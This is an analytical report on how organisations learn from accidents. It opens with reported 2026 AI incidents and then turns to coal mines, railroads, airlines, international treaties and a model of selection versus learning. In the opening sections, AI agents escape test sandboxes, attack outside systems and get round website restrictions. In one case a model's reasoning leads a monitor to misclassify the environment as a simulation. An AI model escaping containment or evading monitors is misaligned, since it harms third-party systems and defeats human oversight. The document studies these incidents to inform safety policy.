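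Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a training pause. Anthropic was responding to its own incidents and the one at AISI, and so only indirectly to OpenAI's accident. It had also taken some precautions before these incidents. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month after finding that it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

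One change came more directly from OpenAI's accident. Anthropic's own agents had used open connections and had no need to defeat a sandbox, but the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) credits OpenAI's disclosure with showing that Anthropic should strengthen the sandboxes themselves. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal tests to better isolated systems and had its models search those systems for weaknesses.

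Anthropic also ran an experiment using the details that OpenAI published. It trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded or allowed cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents. The model tried to leave its simulated sandbox and attack outside systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. This suggests that faulty training tasks can contribute to such incidents. However, a simulation is a limited guide to what a model will do on the internet, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its released models are safer.

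Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices. Testers should:

- cut the test environment off from the internet by default and check this before every test;
- make sure that each task has a permitted solution;
- state clearly which systems the agent may and may not approach;
- monitor agents continuously and stop any run that goes beyond its limits.

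Trajectory's October tests broke at least two of these rules, but Trajectory did not have to follow them, because it was testing what it identified as a Google model with Google's safeguards switched on. A developer can make only its own testers change their practice.

### Whether the new safeguards work

The safeguards are demanding enough to suggest that the companies took the incidents seriously. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, although the amount varies widely. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm. OpenAI calculated afterwards that this system would have alerted its staff more than a day before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

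Anthropic's results were less reassuring. Its new system for blocking dangerous actions reliably detected the behaviour in tests. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. In a reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was unsure how much these figures reveal about behaviour outside the reconstruction.

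Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's September incident is a better test than its calculations about July, and it shows that at least one agent could still evade the stronger controls.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

There is no public sign that Google or Elon Musk's company xAI paused training or testing because of the incidents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

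The evidence on xAI and Chinese developers is especially thin. On 14 October, volunteers writing for the research group Transluce reported that agents based on xAI's Grok 4.5 and on the Chinese GLM and MiniMax models had tried to get round website restrictions during benchmark tests. They did not establish that any attempt had succeeded (Transluce's *Incident Investigations*). The report shows that the behaviour is not confined to American market leaders, but it does not show what xAI or the Chinese companies changed in their own tests. The developers may have had no part in these cases, since anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark on it.

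A lack of disclosures from these companies is not evidence that they had no incidents. Anthropic did not know about its own incidents until it searched, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

### Support for slowing down and resistance to it

On 31 August Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expanded on this in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first regardless of what others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to control the pace and promised to match that commitment. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything.

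Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's delay of Muse. He and Amodei both accept that a company should sometimes wait, but they disagree about whether companies should do so together. A company that pauses alone can lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, which is a good argument for coordination but also a reason for a company in second place to refuse it.

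President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown more directly. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to stifle AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord under which companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It doesn't require anyone to slow down, and Meta and xAI agreed to safeguards that they might have refused as part of a pause. Whether it changes what the companies do will depend on what the auditors may examine and what happens when a company ignores them.

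### What companies have to report

California already had a reporting law when these incidents happened. Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have had to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

But the threshold is high. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, or if the incident amounts to a catastrophe under another part of the law. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents evaded OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking rather than deception. An agent that tried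 to enter a company's systems and failed would rarely qualify.

Other developers would learn little from the California reports, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. The definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Developers that follow the voluntary code accompanying the law also agree to send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But the law largely exempts research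 and testing before a model goes on the market, so the European rules are weakest for the kind of test in which these incidents occurred. An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

OpenAI asked Congress in September to require prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. This would cover many more events than California's law, because it would apply even when nobody was hurt. The Next Web points out that all such reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. Anthropic needed several searches and a lot of computing power to find a breach from January. A company that searches less would have less to report and could look safer. A requirement to review test records regularly would reduce this advantage, although it would cost small developers proportionally more.

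Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that incident reporting should extend beyond the largest developers. They cite a demonstration in June by University of Toronto researchers, in which AI models that anyone can download powered a self-spreading computer worm. By early 2026 people had also deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, many of them for finance and business, and Matias and Zhang want independent reporting to cover these too. The original developer of a downloadable model may never hear about an incident involving it, so a reporting duty on developers alone would miss many such incidents.

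## What makes organisations learn from accidents elsewhere

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few and too recent for statistical analysis, and major nuclear accidents are too rare. Coal mines, railroads and airlines have had enough accidents for researchers to estimate how much one operator's accident improves safety at the others. Most studies of these industries find some improvement, and several find that it depends heavily on regulators and investigators. There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures.

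### Fatal accidents in coal mines

In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), Madsen examined fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to his university, Brigham Young, the federal records he used cover 938 fatal incidents at 20,864 mines. He estimated how much an accident changed the chance of a later fatal accident, both at the same mine and at others.

| Event | Where the risk changed | Change in the chance of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
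|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident | Same mine | −85% | Two years, then faded and was gone after about five |
| Minor accident | Same mine | −7% | One year |
| Fatal accident | Any American mine | −2.5% to −3% | Still present after two years, stronger after three or four, then faded |

The percentage cut at other mines is much smaller than the 85%, but it applies to the whole country. BYU reports that any given mine would have a fatal accident only once in 250 years on average, so an 85% cut at one mine prevents about 0.003 accidents a year. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a cut of 2.5–3% prevents about one a year. A mine that has just had a fatal accident is probably more dangerous than most, but it would have to be about 300 times as dangerous for the two effects to be equal.

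Madsen could not tell from his data why the mines improved. He suspected that people forget the danger because fatal accidents are so rare at any one mine, and that deaths elsewhere remind them to follow existing procedures. According to BYU, tighter regulation is probably why the effect grew after three or four years. Unlike a reminder, a new rule can affect managers who didn't notice the accident or take it seriously, because inspectors can enforce it.

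A 3% reduction per accident cannot compound indefinitely. If each of 39 accidents a year permanently lowered the risk by 2.75%, the risk would fall by about two thirds in the first year and to almost nothing within a decade, but mines went on having fatal accidents.

Fading solves only part of this problem. If each accident's effect lasts five years, the mines are responding to about 195 accidents at any time. Old effects run out as new ones begin, so the risk stays level as long as the number of accidents does. But 195 compounded reductions of 2.75% would leave only 0.4% of the original risk. Mines that never reacted to one another's accidents would therefore have about 9,000 fatal accidents a year, which is not credible.

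The estimate may still describe how mines respond to a few more accidents than usual, since managers notice the change. Part of it may also reflect something other than learning. In either case, mines would have fewer reminders as accidents became rarer, so this kind of learning is unlikely to eliminate accidents.

### Railroads, airlines and outside investigators

*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) studied large American freight railroads between 1975 and 2001. It compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, roughly the rate its managers would regard as normal. A railroad near that level learned mainly from its own experience. When its rate moved away from that level, it learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. The explanation is that managers who get the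 results they expect make small adjustments to what they already do, while unexpected results make them search more widely.

Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours*, later compared four ways in which a railroad could learn:

- analysing its own accidents;
- imitating what other railroads did after theirs;
- adopting recommendations that an outside agency made after investigating a particular accident;
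- obeying regulations that followed an agency's analysis of accidents across the industry.

The railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own, but mostly through agencies' recommendations and regulations. The recommendations helped more than the analyses behind them. This is plausible, because a company given only an analysis has to work out whether the accident is relevant and what to change. However, agencies probably find it easiest to make recommendations when a good remedy exists, and railroads might have adopted some of those remedies anyway.

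*No Firm Is an Island*, Madsen and Desai's 2018 study of large airlines, found that airlines learned faster where outside bodies monitored them more strongly. The effect of monitoring is hard to isolate, because strong regulators are more common in rich countries, whose airlines also tend to have newer aircraft and more money for training.

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 American airlines that had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They asked whether airlines learn more from events with varied causes, and measured variety as

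D = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the proportion of causes in category i, out of 23 categories such as pilot error and maintenance. An airline whose events all had the same kind of cause scores zero, and one with four kinds in equal proportions scores 1.39. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of an airline's recent causes lowered its later rate of events by about 1.7 per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.

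An airline executive gave an example of how this can work. Within a year, one of his airline's pilots took off without de-icing the aircraft, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines. The mistakes seemed unrelated until the airline realised that both crews had been hurrying to leave on time. If both mistakes had involved ice, the airline might only have retrained its pilots.

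This result concerns airlines' own accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan found that outside experience benefited only generalists, meaning airlines that fly many types of aircraft. Generalists averaged 2.8 events per 100,000 departures and specialists 7.4, so specialists apparently learned less from others even though they had more to learn. Generalists may have more staff to study other airlines' accidents, or regulators may watch them more closely. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured outside experience as the total distance that all airlines had flown, which doesn't capture particular crashes and, as they acknowledge, also reflects better technology and new regulations.

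### Banks, rockets and product recalls

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, asked whether American banks were more likely to survive if other lenders had failed or nearly failed. Failures and near-failures in the same local market helped most, whether the lenders were commercial banks or thrifts (savings institutions that mainly make home loans). Local lenders share many borrowers and depend on the same property market, so they can probably learn more easily from each other's bad loans.

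Survival is an imperfect measure of learning, because banks may take over a failed neighbour's customers, which would help them survive even if they had learned nothing.

In *Failing to learn* (2010), Madsen and Desai examined space launches around the world from 1957 to 2004. They found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. The study is mainly about what organisations learn from their own record, but it suggests that other organisations' accidents are valuable because a careful operator has few failures of its own to learn from. Launch failures are also hard to conceal, so competitors at least hear about them (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

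How much an organisation learns may also depend on the kind of failure. *Learning from Failures*, a study of 7,984 product recalls by 108 American companies, found that companies learned more from recalls caused by design faults than from those caused by production slips. A design fault reveals something the company did not know, while a slip usually means that somebody failed to do what the company already knew how to do.

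### Other explanations for the improvement

Accidents can become rarer after a disaster because of new technology, regulation or chance, even if nobody learned from the disaster.

Safer equipment spreads through an industry over many years. Researchers can often remove such trends by comparing operators within the same year, but this doesn't work well for measuring how operators learn from others' accidents. All other mine operators hear about a mine disaster at the same time, so comparing them within that year also removes the effect researchers want to measure.

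If a regulator writes a rule because of an accident and operators change their practice to comply, they have learned from that accident, though not by choice. If the regulator would have issued the rule anyway, regulation is a rival explanation for the change. Researchers can't separate these cases by studying accident rates, so they have to look at how the rule came about.

An unusual year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one simply by chance, which statisticians call regression to the mean. An industry that averages 39 fatal accidents a year would have 50 or more in about one year in twenty by chance alone. The next year would probably have about 39 again, a fall of more than a fifth without any learning. Haunschild and Sullivan considered this problem when they found that an airline's single-cause accidents were followed by fewer of the same type. They argued that chance would also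 have reduced repeats of more complicated accidents, but those repeats did not fall. This is a reasonable defence of that result, but not of the other results.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a more serious problem. Many studies of learning from failure use some version of the formula

chance of failure = α + β × (past successes) + γ × (past failures)

and treat a negative γ as evidence of learning. The article tested this method on 1,000 sets of random outcomes, in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failure regardless of what had happened before. There was nothing to learn in these data, yet the method found statistically significant learning in most of them.

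The reason becomes clear when a series of attempts is divided into groups by the number of past failures. Each group, except possibly the last, is a run of successes that ends with a failure, because each failure raises the count and starts the next group. Within a group, the failure therefore always comes after the largest number of past successes. As a result, the formula associates past successes with a higher chance of failure, and offsets this by associating past failures with a lower one. Standard significance tests also give too many positive results on running totals like these.

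The article then examined American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. By the usual method, hospitals appeared to improve as they accumulated patient deaths. But the same method showed about twice as much "learning" in random data designed to resemble the transplant records. A better method relied only on whether the hospital's previous transplant patient had died within a day. If so, the next patient's chance of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher. The average chance was just over 1%. The estimate is imprecise, and hospitals may have gone through periods of worse results, but it gives no sign that they learned.

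The article lists the 2007 railroad study, Haunschild and Sullivan's study of airlines and the rocket study among those that use similar formulas, but it does not claim to refute them, because each modified the method in some way. The problem applies mainly to learning from a company's own failures, since an accident elsewhere does not interrupt that company's run of successes. But an industry's running total of accidents rises every year while equipment usually improves, so it is easy to mistake one trend for the cause of the other. The direction of these findings is more credible than their size, and it is most credible where documents show that an operator changed something because of a particular accident.

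### Distancing

Cook and Woods, in *Distancing Through Differencing*, describe a chemical fire during maintenance at a large high-technology factory. Automatic systems detected the fire and put it out. Reviewers elsewhere concentrated on how the place, people and circumstances differed from their own, citing some differences that were real and some that were imagined. Cook and Woods present this as a problem even for organisations that are generally very good.

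The same reaction followed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the first 737 MAX crash. A real difference is relevant only if it would have prevented the accident. The design of Western reactors ruled out an explosion like Chernobyl's, but Japan's lower risk of terrorism did not protect its reactors from losing power.

Operators can ignore a lesson even when it comes from another operator with the same equipment. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. Air France, which also flew the Concorde, had not made them when one of its aircraft crashed in 2000. Air France could not have claimed that its aircraft had a different design, but cost or delay might explain its inaction just as well as distancing would.

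By contrast, Mitsuhashi (2012) found that managers at Japanese nuclear operators learned less from an outside event if it was almost identical to one they had already encountered or heard about, presumably because they thought they had nothing new to learn from it. This may help explain why operators repeat errors that others have already made. It is also a problem for organisations such as INPO and WANO that circulate large numbers of reports, because staff who have read about five stuck valves may pay little attention to a report of a sixth, even if they never fixed their own.

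A mandatory change, such as an airworthiness directive, avoids both problems. But regulators can make the same mistakes, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

### Near misses that make people feel safer

A near miss is a warning that does little harm, but people often find it reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that managers judge near misses by their outcomes, count them as successes and then feel safer, even though the statistical risk may not have changed.

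*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines how people respond to near misses involving hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. The way investigators describe a near miss may therefore affect whether anyone acts on it.

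An operator can rationally feel slightly safer after a fault occurs without causing a disaster. Suppose it thinks the fault leads to disaster either 1% or 10% of the time, and considers these equally likely. One occurrence without a disaster should lower its average estimate from 5.5% to 5.29%, which justifies very little relief. If the operator had not known that the fault could occur, it should be more worried than before.

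Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied whether American airlines learned from near misses between 1990 and 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. Kim and Miner's findings on banks fit this pattern, because a bank's near-failure alarms nearby banks in a way that a small accounting error does not.

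Minor accidents had little effect in the coal mines Madsen studied, as the 7% figure shows. He recommended that mines try harder to learn from such accidents, and that investigators focus on finding out what happened rather than on punishing people. Aviation's confidential reporting system already does much of this.

### Forgetting

Even successful learning may not last. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argued that a serious error makes a company concentrate on safety, which takes attention away from efficiency and innovation. As time passes, managers return to those aims until another error occurs.

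Researchers tested the idea on 146 pharmaceutical companies between 1997 and 2004. According to *Never Again…*, an account by Avnet, one of the researchers, a third of the companies had a serious drug error in that period. Those companies then applied for significantly fewer patents and tested their drugs more, but their caution later declined. Patent applications are a rough measure of a company's priorities, but the pattern shows that focusing on safety drew attention away from innovation, which gave managers a reason to abandon their caution.

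UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) lists causes of forgetting, including staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors and a long period without serious errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* adds that the media and the public lose interest. Early success in preventing a repeat also convinces the company that it has solved the problem.

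Turnover alone could explain much of the forgetting in coal mines, where 37% of employees leave each year. Madsen found that the effect had disappeared five years after an accident. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of the people who were at the mine during the accident would still work there by then. New employees probably leave more often than experienced ones, which would make the true share higher.

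After three or four years, the effect on other mines was growing, while the effect at the original mine was wearing off. If regulation was the reason, the rules lasted longer than people's memories of the accident. Equipment can last even longer, as the seawalls built after Fukushima suggest. But a later manager may neglect both rules and equipment to save money if people no longer understand their purpose.

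### Five conditions for international agreement

Operators can learn from a foreign accident without a treaty, but a treaty can oblige reluctant governments to take part. The Option Space examined several crises and proposed that a warning shot is more likely to produce an international agreement if five conditions are already in place:

- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring governments together;
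- clear attribution, meaning good evidence of what caused the harm;
- harm that crosses borders;
- political alignment, so that governments' interests favour cooperation;
- a solution that they can adopt quickly.

The Option Space drew these conditions from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and the COVID-19 pandemic. The ozone case fits them best. In 1974 scientists proposed that common industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from harmful sunlight, but the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. When scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme had already done preparatory work for a treaty. The chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes and no longer opposed regulation, and the American government supported a strong agreement. Governments adopted the Montreal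 Protocol in 1987, and the world has since phased out about 98% of the chemicals relative to 1990 levels.

The table adds Bhopal and Fukushima to The Option Space's four cases.

| Case | Institution | Clear attribution | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Available solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mainly domestic | Voluntary standards and inspections |
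| Bhopal | Yes | Partly | No | Weak | Yes | A convention in 1993 that few countries ratified |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty in two years |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Source clear, cause disputed | Yes | Yes, on notification | Yes, for notification | Two binding conventions in five months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes, but expensive | Voluntary plan and a non-binding declaration |
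| COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Binding treaty in 2025, without the United States |

The conditions explain the contrast between Chernobyl and Fukushima fairly well. The same institution was available both times, but political alignment and cross-border harm were largely missing after Fukushima.

Attribution after Chernobyl was only partial. Everyone soon knew where the radiation had come from, but the official explanation of the explosion was seriously incomplete for years. This did not delay the conventions, because a duty to warn neighbours makes sense whatever causes an accident, but a treaty on reactor design would have needed the right cause. What governments need to know about an accident therefore depends on what they want to agree about.

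COVID-19 shows that an agreement is possible even if some conditions are missing. Governments disputed the origin of the virus and rich countries secured most of the early vaccines for themselves, yet members of the World Health Organization completed a treaty after more than three years of negotiation, although it has no direct enforcement power. The 2003 SARS outbreak led to stronger international health regulations within two years. The Option Space gives these regulations less weight because they revised an existing framework, but they do bind governments.

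Some important agreements were reached without any physical harm across borders beforehand. Governments signed the aviation treaty in 1944 because they expected international flights to need common rules, before most of the crashes that later led to safety improvements. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was a near miss, but it made the shared danger obvious enough that within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests.

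Six cases are also too few to show which of the five conditions matters. The Option Space chose the conditions after reviewing four of these cases, so those four cannot test them independently. It calls the result a rough map rather than a predictive model. Political alignment is especially hard to judge in advance. Governments that sign a treaty will usually seem, in retrospect, to have had compatible interests.

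A treaty is also a poor measure of how much operators learned from an accident. Three Mile Island changed how operators worked in many countries without leading to a treaty. Chernobyl quickly led to two, but the modifications that made the remaining RBMK reactors safer did not result from those treaties.

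## Learning compared with the removal of careless actors

Accidents can make a group safer by removing its careless members only if those members leave. In the best-known cases, most of them stayed. The table adds two airlines, Pan Am and ValuJet, because people often describe them as destroyed by a crash.

| Accident | Actor responsible | What became of it | What others changed |
|---|---|---|---|
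| Comet crashes, 1954 | De Havilland | Became part of Hawker Siddeley in 1960 | Britain required fatigue tests on complete cabins |
| TWA 514, 1974 | Trans World Airlines and the FAA | TWA flew until 2001; the FAA still regulates | All American airliners got ground-proximity warnings |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | General Public Utilities | Stayed in nuclear power until about 2000 | Utilities began inspecting one another |
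| Bhopal, 1984 | Union Carbide | Shrank, then became a Dow subsidiary in 2001 | New American and European laws on hazardous plants |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The plant and the Soviet nuclear ministry | The plant ran until 2000; the state broke up in 1991 | Two conventions and an international inspection body |
| Lockerbie bombing, 1988 | Bombers; Pan Am's security failed to stop them | Pan Am closed in December 1991 | Congress tightened airport security |
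| ValuJet 592, 1996 | ValuJet and a maintenance contractor | Bought a smaller airline and took its name | The FAA required fire protection in more cargo holds |
| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO | The state took control; it restarted a reactor in 2026 | Stress tests, portable equipment and Germany's closures |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Boeing | Still sells the aircraft | Foreign regulators made their own assessments |

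Pan Am is the only company here that shut down within ten years. But histories of famous accidents mostly cover large companies, which are harder to ruin than small ones. LaMia, a Bolivian charter airline, is one of the clearest cases of elimination in aviation. In November 2016 one of its aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed near Medellín in Colombia, killing 71 people, including the pilot, who was also one of the airline's owners. Bolivia suspended the airline's licence within days.

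### Pan Am and ValuJet

Pan Am was in trouble long before a bomb destroyed Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, killing 270 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Pan Am Ceases Operations After 64 Years in Sky* traces the decline to a poorly matched merger in 1979, after which the airline spent most of the 1980s selling its headquarters and best routes to raise cash. When Pan Am filed for bankruptcy in January 1991, it blamed the bombing, fuel prices during the Gulf crisis and the weak economy (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

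The later troubles seem to have done more damage than the bombing. Pan Am lost $336.6 million in 1989, the year after the bombing, and $662.9 million in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times. More than half of the 1990 loss came in the last three months, when fuel was expensive and fewer people were flying. The bombing probably made Pan Am fail sooner, but a healthier airline could have survived it. United Airlines took over Pan Am's London routes, so those flights continued.

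ValuJet is a clearer case of damage from a crash, but it survived. The young low-cost airline had grown very fast and already had a poor reputation for safety. On 11 May 1996, oxygen generators that a contractor had wrongly prepared for shipping caught fire in the hold of one of its aircraft, which crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA grounded ValuJet the next month, let it fly again in September and then restricted its growth. Warwick reported in Flight International that the airline lost over $41 million in 1996 and nearly $19 million in the next three months, but still had about $130 million in cash.

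ValuJet used some of this money to buy AirTran Airways for $62 million, and gave up its own name. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the two airlines would keep separate operating certificates, so the deal did not need the FAA's approval. In American company records, AirTran Airlines is the same company as ValuJet, so anyone who counted airline names would wrongly conclude that ValuJet had been eliminated.

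However, Aviation Strategy, a trade journal, reported that the company reformed its maintenance, organisation and pay, which permanently raised some of its costs, and that it passed every later FAA inspection "with flying colours". The company learned from its own accident under pressure from a regulator. AirTran's previous owner blamed the aftermath of ValuJet's crash for its own $7 million loss, so the public also punished an airline that had done nothing wrong.

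### What a crash costs an airline in the market

Customers and investors could in principle remove careless airlines without help from regulators. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, some people feared that competition would lead companies to neglect safety, so economists began to study whether customers and investors do this in practice.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand for an airline's flights after an accident with the demand expected without one. They found that accidents had little or no effect on demand before deregulation, and only weak signs of an effect afterwards. Share values fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was small compared with the harm to society.

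Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put Borenstein and Zimmerman's average loss of share value at $4.5 million. The temporary loss of demand came to about 15% of one month's revenue, or roughly $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. The two figures may differ partly because lost revenue is not the same as lost profit. Even at a very low value of $1 million per life, a crash that killed 100 people would cost society more than 20 times what shareholders lost.

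Borenstein and Zimmerman point out that insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs after an accident, but not the loss of customers. This coverage makes a careless airline less likely to go bankrupt after an accident, and it also gives the airline less reason to improve unless its premiums rise.

Share prices may respond more strongly to bad management than an average over all crashes shows. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes by fault and found that share prices fell significantly when the airline was to blame but not when it wasn't. Investors apparently treated a crash as evidence about the company. Selection against carelessness requires this response, and the penalty must also be large enough to force the company out of business.

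Manufacturers seem to pay more. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) estimated that a fatal crash that raised doubts about an aircraft's structure cost its maker $21.3 million on average, and that regulation and lawsuits did not fully explain the loss. Airlines know much more about the aircraft they buy than passengers do, and have more reason to avoid a bad one.

Scheraga and Ornstein are more sceptical in *Market forces and airline safety*. They also found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but attributed them to short-term traders and concluded that the losses give airlines no direct reason to improve safety. The studies interpret the falls differently, but none of the falls they report would threaten a large airline's survival. ValuJet's losses were much greater relative to its size, and the grounding caused part of them.

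### Replacement and adaptation

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman started a research tradition that gives elimination a much larger role. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they proposed studying organisations much as ecologists study species, as an alternative to the dominant view that organisations adapt to their surroundings. They argued that strong pressures keep an organisation from changing. In the classical version of the theory, as Singh and Lumsden summarise it in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990), populations change largely because new organisations appear and old ones dissolve.

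Hannan and Freeman later argued that selection produces this resistance to change. Modern societies favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to repeat its routines accurately, and the better it does this, the harder it is to change. An airline is safer when its crews follow the same checklist every day, but it may also be slow to notice that the checklist is wrong.

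The theory does not easily explain the record of American nuclear plants. Their average outage risk fell by nearly half over about fifteen years, although almost all the original plants remained. Defenders could reply that Hannan and Freeman distinguished an organisation's core from its periphery, and that better training and procedures did not change a nuclear utility's core. Very few operators gave up the technology unless a government made them. So the theory may describe whether operators give up a technology better than it describes how they come to run it more safely.

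Singh and Lumsden also discuss a question similar to the main one here, which is why new organisations fail more often than old ones. Organisations may improve with age, or some could be frail from the beginning and fail early, leaving the sturdier ones to grow old. In models that allow for such hidden differences, failure rates still decline with age, which suggests that elimination of the frail is not the whole explanation. However, these studies measure business failure rather than accidents.

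Levinthal (1991), in *Organizational Adaptation and Environmental Selection*, argued that learning and selection depend on each other. An organisation that learns settles into the routines that have worked for it, which makes it more stable. Selection needs this stability because it can favour one organisation over another only if their differences last. If careful operators became reckless and reckless ones became careful every year, removing an operator after an accident would not lower the next year's average hazard. Levinthal's later book, *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation*, calls this the problem of a "moving target".

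In *Myopia of Selection*, Levinthal and Posen (2007) simulated organisations that searched by trial and error for better combinations of practices, while selection removed the worst performers before the search was over. Because selection was based on current results, it sometimes removed organisations that would have done well later. Organisations that first improved one part of their business made quick gains and survived the early removals more often. Those that worked on everything together had worse results at first, but the ones that survived did better on average.

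A company that rebuilds its safety system could have the same problem. When it starts investigating near misses seriously, it will record more of them, and a regulator or customer who looks only at the count may punish it for improving. The simulation shows that such mistakes are possible, but not how often they affect real companies.

### The break-even number of actors

The Price equation separated the effects of elimination and learning over a year. To compare them for a single accident, suppose that a group has N actors with a mean hazard of m, and that the next accident removes the actor responsible. The chance that this is a particular actor is proportional to its hazard. The expected hazard of the removed actor is therefore

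E(h²) / m = m × (1 + CV²)

Here h is an actor's hazard and CV² is the variance of the hazards divided by m². The more the actors differ relative to their average, the larger CV² is. The group's hazards originally added up to N × m. After the removed actor's share is subtracted, the mean among the rest is

(N × m − m × (1 + CV²)) / (N − 1) = m × (1 − CV² / (N − 1))

The accident thus lowers the mean hazard by a fraction CV² / (N − 1). If each survivor also cuts its own hazard by a fraction L after seeing the accident, learning contributes more than elimination when

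N > 1 + CV² / L

In the example of ten operators, five have a hazard of 1% and five have a hazard of 10%. The mean is 5.5% and CV² is about 0.67, so removing the operator responsible for a disaster lowers the mean by about 7.4%. If L is 3%, close to Madsen's estimate for coal mines, elimination has more than twice the effect of learning. With the same spread of hazards, learning has the larger effect when there are 24 or more actors.

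| Number of actors | Fall in mean hazard from one removal, CV² = 0.25 | Fall in mean hazard from one removal, CV² = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| 24 | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Removing one careless actor matters less in a larger group, whereas everyone can learn from the same accident. Learning has a very large advantage among coal mines, since the figures from Madsen's university imply that about 9,750 operated at a time. Removing one mine would match a 3% improvement at every mine only if about 33 mines carried all the risk, each with more than one fatal accident per year.

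The effects of learning and removal are closer in size for American nuclear plants. Before Three Mile Island, the worst of the 47 plants in the outage study had 2.13 times the average outage risk. CV² therefore cannot have been more than 1.13, and losing one plant would have lowered the mean by at most 2.5%. The actual reduction would probably have been much smaller, since most plants were much nearer the average. But outage risk is only a rough substitute for accident hazard, and hidden faults may have made a few plants far more dangerous than their outages indicated.

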